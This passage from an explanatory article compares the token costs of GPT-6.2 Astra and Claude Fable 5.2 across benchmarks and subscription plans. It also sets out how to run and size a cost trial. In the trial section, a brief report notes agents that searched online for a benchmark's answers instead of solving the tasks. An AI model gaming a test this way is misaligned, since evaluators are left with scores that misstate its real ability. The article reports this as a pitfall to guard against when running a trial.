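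This weighted average differs from the total bill divided by the number of tasks. If an index had two equally weighted tests, one with 100 long jobs at $50 each and one with 1,000 questions at 10 cents each, the total bill would be $5,100, or $4.64 per task. The weighted average would be $25.05, because the long jobs would get half the weight despite being about a tenth of the tasks. In the real index, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond contain 78% of the tasks but have 25% of the weight, so the published cost per task mostly reflects long jobs.

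It is harder to tune a model for the index than for Agents' Last Exam, whose current tasks are public. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that 60% of the index uses private tasks or withheld answers.

### The ratio on the Intelligence Index

At max effort, Fable 5.2 scores 65 and costs $26.54 per task, the highest cost of the 73 models in Artificial Analysis' cost ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62, up from GPT-6 Astra's 57. The text of Artificial Analysis' launch article doesn't give GPT-6.2 Astra's cost in dollars. It would be $1.33 per task at 5% of Fable's cost, or $4.42 at a sixth.

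Token totals make the 5% figure look unlikely. Fable processed 28.3 billion input tokens and wrote 275 million. If 95% of the input came from the cache, as it did for Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, the whole run cost about $27,700. Five percent of that is about $1,385, which would buy 35 million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra if input were free. GPT-6 Astra wrote 54.3 million tokens at max effort, so GPT-6.2 Astra would have to write at least 36% fewer.

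A ratio between 10% and 20% is more plausible. The 20% figure assumes that GPT-6.2 Astra produced as many output tokens as GPT-6 Astra, with the same mix of cached input, uncached input and output as GPT-6 Astra had on Agents' Last Exam. The 10% figure assumes that it used 22% fewer tokens and had 60% fewer input tokens per output token, because Fable 5.2 had 60% fewer on the index than Fable 5 had on Agents' Last Exam.

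Both figures are ratios of total bills rather than of Artificial Analysis' weighted averages. They would also be too high if Fable missed the cache more often than assumed. Anyone who can read Astra's cost per task off Artificial Analysis' chart can divide that cost by $26.54 and use the result instead of this estimate.

Most of the models on the index's cost frontier are OpenAI's, and the rest are Anthropic's and Meta's. Fable is on it because it has the highest score, so a customer has to decide whether three more points are worth the extra money.

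GPT-6.2 Sol scores the same as GPT-6 Astra here at about 15% of the cost per task. This supports another of OpenAI's ratios, because it is close to the one seventh that the company reported on LifeVal.

Cost per task doesn't include the expense of dealing with wrong answers. A wrong guess may cost less than a cent in tokens but much more if someone acts on it. At max effort, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% on AA-Omniscience, which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer.

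### Anthropic's case for Fable

Anthropic's launch material came out eight days before OpenAI's claim, so it compares Fable with GPT-6 Astra and doesn't address the 5% figure. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) emphasises a lower price and says the models generate output up to 30% faster than their predecessors. The extra speed doesn't reduce the bill, because customers pay for tokens rather than time.

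The stronger evidence on efficiency is in Anthropic's system card for the two models. Franzen gives its average costs for FrontierCode 2.0.

| Model and effort level | Cost per task |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, high | $6.72 |
| Opus 5.5, max | $12.82 |
| Fable 5.2, max | $44.70 |

Fable at high effort got nearly the same result as Opus 5.5 at max effort for about half the cost, even though Opus's prices for uncached input and output are half of Fable's. Anthropic can therefore argue that its most expensive model is sometimes the cheaper choice. Franzen suggests using Fable for jobs where retries already waste time and money, such as a bug that is still unsolved after several rounds of diagnosis.

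The same figures show how much a cost comparison can depend on Fable's settings. Fable cost 6.7 times as much at max as at high, and it did worse at max than at xhigh, the level in between. Another model that cost $2.24 per task on this test would cost 5% as much as Fable at max and 33% as much as Fable at high.

If Fable ran at max effort on Agents' Last Exam, and high effort would cut its cost by the same factor of 6.7 there, OpenAI's 5% would also become about a third. That saving would more than account for the factor of almost four that the older models' token use doesn't explain.

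LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) concludes that Fable is worth using only in its high-effort mode and is less effective at medium and low effort. A customer who needs Fable's best results can't assume the cheapest setting will provide them.

Anthropic's Fable also had better coding results at its launch than the older GPT-6 Astra. Fable scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 at xhigh, compared with 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra, and 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, compared with 65.5%. GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, so Fable may well still be ahead on some programming work.

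### GDPx, coding agents and the Vals Index

The clearest independent evidence that Astra can beat Fable on both score and cost comes from GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Its 206 tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. Kan and colleagues report that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. They also found that OpenAI's models had the best scores at every cost level except the very lowest, where a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek led.

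Fable is therefore not on this frontier. Only Astra scored higher, so Astra must have cost no more than Fable. The frontier alone doesn't show whether Astra cost 5% as much as Fable or 95%. Astra's lead of 2.9 points is also small enough to be due to chance on a test of this size.

Kan and colleagues say that safeguards lowered both models' overall scores, and they publish a second ranking without cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where safeguards sometimes intervene. A task that a model refuses at the start costs almost nothing, so refusals can make a model look both weaker and cheaper than it is on the tasks it accepts.

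In September, Artificial Analysis compared earlier models from the two families on its Coding Agent Index. It found that GPT-6 Astra in Codex matched Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code at less than half the cost per task. On the first version of Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6 Astra cost 25% as much as Fable 5. "Less than half" could mean 25%, but it more often means something nearer 50%, which would make the cost gap on Agents' Last Exam unusually wide.

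If token use were unchanged and the token mix matched the worked task, "less than half" would become "less than 60%" at November's prices. But GPT-6.2 Astra may use fewer tokens than its predecessor on this index, since several of its effort levels are on the cost frontier, and Fable 5.2's token use may have changed too.

Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* has results from early October, before either new model came out, but it includes Fable 5.2's predecessor, Fable 5.1. That model cost $28.71 per test on the Vals Index, which covers work such as finance and software. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $32.14 and scored slightly higher, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest and cost $15.68.

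Fable 5.1 thus cost 11% less than Opus 5.5, even though its cached input was 25% more expensive and its other tokens cost two and a half times as much. It must have used tokens much more sparingly, since at Opus prices its tokens would have cost at most $22.97 per test. Fable models are therefore not always as expensive to run as they were on other tests.

The table collects the comparisons between OpenAI's and Anthropic's top models. The last row covers the older pair, and a dash means that neither model's cost is given above.

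| Test | Astra's result | Fable's result | Cost per task | Astra's cost relative to Fable's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 5.5 points higher | | — | 5% |
| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | More than twice Fable's pass rate | | — | About 17% |
| Intelligence Index v5 | 62 | 65 | Fable: $26.54 | Estimated 10% to 20% |
| GDPx | 19.3% | 16.4% | — | No more than 100% |
| Coding Agent Index (GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5) | 67 | About 67 | — | Less than 50% |

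Astra is cheaper than Fable in every row, but the only ratio as low as 5% is the one OpenAI highlighted. The next lowest published figure also comes from OpenAI. The independent tests also found Astra cheaper, but none found a cost difference as large as OpenAI claims.

### Why the ratio changes from test to test

Models answer some test questions, such as those in HLE-Diamond, in one go, without rereading anything. The prompts are short and output tokens have the same price for both models, so the cost ratio is close to the ratio of output tokens. For Astra to cost 5% as much as Fable on such a test, Fable would have to produce about 20 times as many output tokens. Across the whole Intelligence Index, Fable produced five times as many as GPT-6 Astra.

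The same difference in behaviour can produce a larger cost gap on longer jobs. Suppose Fable always takes five times as many steps as Astra, the cache works perfectly, and both run like the hypothetical agent from the worked task, which starts with 10,400 tokens and adds 800 at each step.

| | Astra | Fable | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short job (5 and 25 steps) | $0.23 | $0.83 | 27% |
| Long job (100 and 500 steps) | $4.68 | $34.19 | 14% |

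In the short job, a good part of each model's bill is for reading the same initial prompt. In the long job, most of Fable's bill is for rereading. Fable's lower price for cached input reduces the effect. At Astra's cached rate, Fable's long job would cost $55 and the ratio would be 8%.

A test with many long jobs, such as Agents' Last Exam, therefore tends to favour the model that takes fewer steps. The legal test and the Intelligence Index also include multistep work, but the index mixes it with short questions.

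The choice of harness can also change the cost ratio by a factor of two or more, as GPT-6 Astra's costs on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Tests that run each model in its developer's own software measure a product that customers can buy, while tests that run every model in the same harness come closer to isolating the model.

OpenAI's surcharge for long prompts could also raise Astra's cost. The software directory TrustList lists the surcharge for GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI's current price list does not. If it applies, Astra's cost advantage shrinks on tests where the harness lets conversations grow beyond 272,000 tokens.

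## Estimating cost and usage on your own work

The cost ratio between Astra and Fable varies so much with the job, the harness and the effort level that a published ratio can't replace a trial on a customer's own work.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) shows how to report the results of such a trial. It covers 21,730 test runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total and used common software that tracked tokens and costs. It reports accuracy alongside cost in dollars and tokens, and identifies the models on the cost frontier. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of scientific data analysis, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much.

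Token counts are worth keeping because prices change. A company that recorded its token use with Fable 5.1 can calculate what the same runs would cost at Fable 5.2's prices, but it would have to guess if it had kept only the bill.

### Running a trial

1. Pick about 40 recent jobs at random, so that long, short, easy and hard jobs appear about as often as they normally do. Remove the finished work from any folder the agent can reach. Kapoor and colleagues found agents searching online for a benchmark's answers instead of solving the task.

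2. Decide what counts as success before running anything. For a budget, that might be correct totals, working formulas and a note of any missing data. If possible, the person judging the results shouldn't know which model produced them.

3. Use the harness you'll use afterwards. If the real choice is between Astra in Codex and Fable in Claude Code, test those combinations. Run both models in the same week and buy access directly from the developers, because Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without changing its name.

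4. Try at least two effort levels per model, such as high and max. The names don't guarantee equal amounts of reasoning across companies, so compare the results and costs of all four combinations. In the leaderboard's tests, more reasoning lowered accuracy in most cases. Those models are now old, but Fable 5.2 also did worse at max than at xhigh on FrontierCode 2.0.

5. For every run, record uncached input, cached input, cache writes and output, along with any fees for tools such as web search. Also note the running time, the minutes a person spent checking the result, and whether Fable's fallback model stepped in. Count the fallback's answer as Fable's, since a customer would receive the same answer.

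6. Calculate cost per task and cost per success for each combination.

It's best to start with three or four jobs and read the full record of what the agent did. Kapoor and colleagues discovered only after an expensive set of runs that one harness had leaked test data to the model, and had to discard the results. The records also show harmful actions that a final grade can miss, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card.

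Testing forty jobs on two models at two effort levels takes 160 runs. At the prices of the earlier worked task, they would cost about $870. At the rough estimates for Agents' Last Exam, $2.40 per task for Astra and $50 for Fable, they would cost about $4,200. Judging each result for ten minutes would take about 27 hours. A full trial therefore makes sense for a company that spends thousands of dollars a month on these models, but not for someone who spends $50 a month.

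### When the cheaper model costs more

In this invented example, two models attempt the same 40 jobs. A person whose time costs $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking each result and 45 minutes redoing each job a model got wrong.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Total token bill | $60 | $120 |
| Jobs completed correctly | 12 | 30 |
| Cost per task | $1.50 | $3.00 |
| Cost per success | $5.00 | $4.00 |
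| Checking, per job | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Rework, averaged over all jobs | $31.50 | $11.25 |
| **Tokens, checking and rework, per job** | **$43.00** | **$24.25** |

Model X costs half as much per task but 25% more per success, because it succeeds only 40% as often. In general, a model that is cheaper per task costs more per success when its success rate relative to the other model's is lower than its relative cost per task. If Astra really cost 5% as much per task as Fable on a customer's work, Fable would be cheaper per success only if Astra succeeded less than 5% as often, which is very unlikely for two models this close in ability.

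Cost per success leaves out every cost of failure except tokens. When the example includes a person's time, Model X costs 77% more than Model Y, and tokens make up only 3% of Model X's total. At $60 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $10. The worked task cost $5.90 with Astra, about as much as six minutes of that person's time.

To see whether a better success rate justifies a more expensive model, divide the extra token cost per task by the cost of redoing a failed job:

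required gain in success rate = extra token cost per task / cost of rework per failure

Suppose Fable costs $50 per task and Astra $2.40, and your time is worth $60 an hour. If redoing a failed job takes an hour, Fable's success rate would have to be 79 percentage points higher than Astra's to make up for the extra $47.60. If redoing it takes eight hours, 10 points would be enough. If Fable costs only $2 more per task than Astra, 3.3 points would be enough for the one-hour job.

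This formula assumes that checking takes equally long for both models and catches every mistake. Neither is certain. Keverenge reports that early testers found the new OpenAI models' summaries unnecessarily hard to understand, which would make checking slower. In one case, days of attempted coding improvements reportedly left a project performing worse. But testers also said Astra spotted problems other models had missed, which could save time. These are anecdotes, so a trial should time checking separately for each model.

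### How many jobs are enough

If *d* is the share of jobs that one model completes and the other fails, and Δ is the true difference in success rate, the number of jobs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

*n* = 7.84 × *d* / Δ²

If the models' results differ on 30% of jobs, detecting a 20-point difference takes about 60 jobs, a 10-point difference about 235, and a 5-point difference about 940. A trial with 40 jobs can therefore show that one model is much worse, but it can't reliably detect a small difference.

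Costs are harder to estimate because a few very long runs can make up most of the bill. Suppose 95% of jobs cost $2 and 5% cost $60 because the agent gets stuck in a loop. The true average is $4.90, but a trial of 20 jobs could easily include none of the $60 jobs and show an average of $2.

| Expensive runs among 20 jobs | Chance | Average cost in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | $2.00 |
| 1 | 38% | $4.90 |
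| 2 | 19% | $7.80 |
| 3 or more | 8% | $10.70 or more |

Estimating this average to within 20% at 95% confidence would take about 640 jobs. Setting a spending limit per job is cheaper. With a $10 limit, a job stuck in a loop would add at most $10 to the bill and count as a failure. The real bills will resemble the measured ones only if the limit stays in place after the trial.

A twenty-fold cost difference is much easier to detect than a 20% difference. Suppose the ratio between the two models' costs typically varies by a factor of three from job to job. If ten jobs gave a typical ratio of 20, the 95% range would be about 9 to 44, which rules out equal costs. Detecting a 20% difference would take about 285 jobs.

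That calculation concerns the typical job rather than the total bill. You can estimate the uncertainty in the ratio of total bills by drawing 40 jobs at random from the 40 in the trial, allowing repeats, and recalculating the ratio. Each job drawn includes both models' results. If you repeat this a few thousand times, the middle 95% of the ratios gives a reasonable range. If removing one job changes the ratio a lot, the trial is too small.

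### How subscription plans count usage

For subscribers, the cost of a job is how much of the plan's allowance it uses.

ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's tool for longer office tasks, shares one allowance with Codex. OpenAI says this allowance doesn't correspond to a fixed number of messages or tasks. Longer inputs and outputs, higher effort, extra steps and, usually, fast mode use more of it, and failed jobs count towards it too. Some plans have both a five-hour limit and a weekly limit, and work stops when either runs out. The Pro plans currently have no five-hour limit. For a Plus subscriber, OpenAI estimates 5 to 45 messages with GPT-6 Astra in five hours.

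OpenAI's rate card for business plans lists exact rates for businesses that pay with credits. Tokens in Work and Codex cost 25 credits for each dollar they would cost at the developer price, except cache writes, which are free. Messages in ordinary chat have a fixed price. GPT-6.2 Sol costs 10 credits per message at medium, high or extra high effort, so shorter answers don't save credits.

OpenAI doesn't necessarily count included usage the same way as purchased credits. On the $500 Pro plan, for example, GPT-6 Astra's Ultrafast mode uses the included allowance at eight times the standard rate but purchased credits at six times.

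According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, subscribers with Max or Ultra plans, or premium team seats, can use up to half their weekly limit on Fable models, which use up the limit faster than other Claude models do. After that, they can pay for more usage or switch models. Pro plans and standard team seats don't include Fable usage, so customers pay for it from the first message.

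The 5% figure is a poor guide for subscribers. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber can use GPT-6.2 Astra at no extra charge until the allowance runs out, whereas a Claude Pro subscriber pays extra for every Fable job. For a Max subscriber, the half-week cap may matter more than the cost of each job.

### Whether fewer output tokens mean more jobs

OpenAI says subscribers can do more work because the model produces fewer output tokens, but the rate card suggests that lower rates matter much more than the drop in tokens for Astra. The table applies credit rates to the earlier worked task. The last column assumes that the new model produces 22% fewer output tokens, as OpenAI found on GDPval v2, and uses the same number of input tokens.

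| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra, same tokens | GPT-6.2 Astra, 22% less output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 62.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Cached input | 118.8 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Output | 62.5 | 50.0 | 39.0 |
| **Total credits** | **243.8** | **147.5** | **136.5** |

The lower rates alone would let a customer do 65% more jobs with the same credits. Using 22% fewer output tokens adds only another 8%, because input accounts for two thirds of the remaining cost. If input tokens also fell by 22%, the gain from lower token use would be 28%.

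OpenAI lists average usage per message for a small group of enterprise customers on an older billing system. GPT-6.2 Astra averages about 9 credits and GPT-6 Astra about 16, so the same credits cover about 78% more messages with GPT-6.2 Astra. That is close to the 79% the table implies, but the match is partly luck, because the averages are rounded and the actual increase could be anywhere from 63% to 94%.

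GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol both average about 4 credits. Their token rates are also the same, so OpenAI's claim that Sol subscribers can do more on the same plan depends entirely on GPT-6.2 Sol using fewer tokens. Rounding could hide a gain of up to 29%, or a loss.

### The metering error at launch

Subscribers' first impressions of the new models were too favourable because OpenAI mistakenly discounted usage for most users during launch week (The News International, *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error*, 2026). The same article reports that after the correction, users would reach their limits 40% faster with Astra and 25% faster with Sol than the week before. OpenAI said in a statement that "the same work will use more of your plan's usage allowance" (Barlow, *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*, 2026). An earlier email to subscribers disclosed the problem but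 gave no figures (Gupta, *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, 2026).

An allowance that covered 100 Astra jobs in launch week would cover about 71 after the correction, and one that covered 100 Sol jobs would cover 80. If included usage follows the credit rates, a subscriber who switched from GPT-6 Astra could have run about 2.5 times as many jobs in launch week and about 1.8 times as many after the correction.

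OpenAI didn't charge for the difference afterwards, and it gave Go, Plus, Pro and Business subscribers one extra reset of their allowance. 凤凰网's *OpenAI承认GPT-6.2计费出错* (2026) reports that Thibault Sottiaux, who works on Codex, said allowances still last longer than with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The rate card supports the comparison with GPT-6 Astra, but there is little evidence for the one with GPT-6.1 Sol besides OpenAI's statement.

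Changes to subscription plans can also distort a comparison. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show that the $100 and $500 Pro plans doubled their Work and Codex allowances on 29 October, less than three weeks before the launch. A subscriber who compared early October with late November could mistake that increase for an improvement in the model. Anthropic also gave eligible subscribers extra Fable usage for a limited time after launching Fable 5.2.

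Once such offers end, subscribers can measure their own usage by noting the percentage in the usage settings, running ten similar jobs at one effort level, and checking the percentage again. A single job would give a nearly useless estimate because the percentages are rounded to whole numbers. If the weekly meter goes from 20% to 32%, each job uses about 1.2%, and a full week covers about 83 jobs. At 1.2% per job, a Claude Max subscriber would reach the cap on Fable after about 41 jobs.

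### Common mistakes

Several shortcuts can make an estimate wrong by a large factor:

- Comparing only list prices. They don't show how many tokens each model needs for a job.
- Mixing effort levels. Comparing Fable at max with another model at high could create most of a cost gap.
- Ignoring cached input. Leaving it out of the worked task gives $4.00 for both models and hides the difference between their bills.
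- Carrying a ratio from one kind of work to another. A law firm that spends $10,000 a month on Fable might budget $500 for Astra based on Agents' Last Exam. OpenAI's own legal test suggests $1,700.
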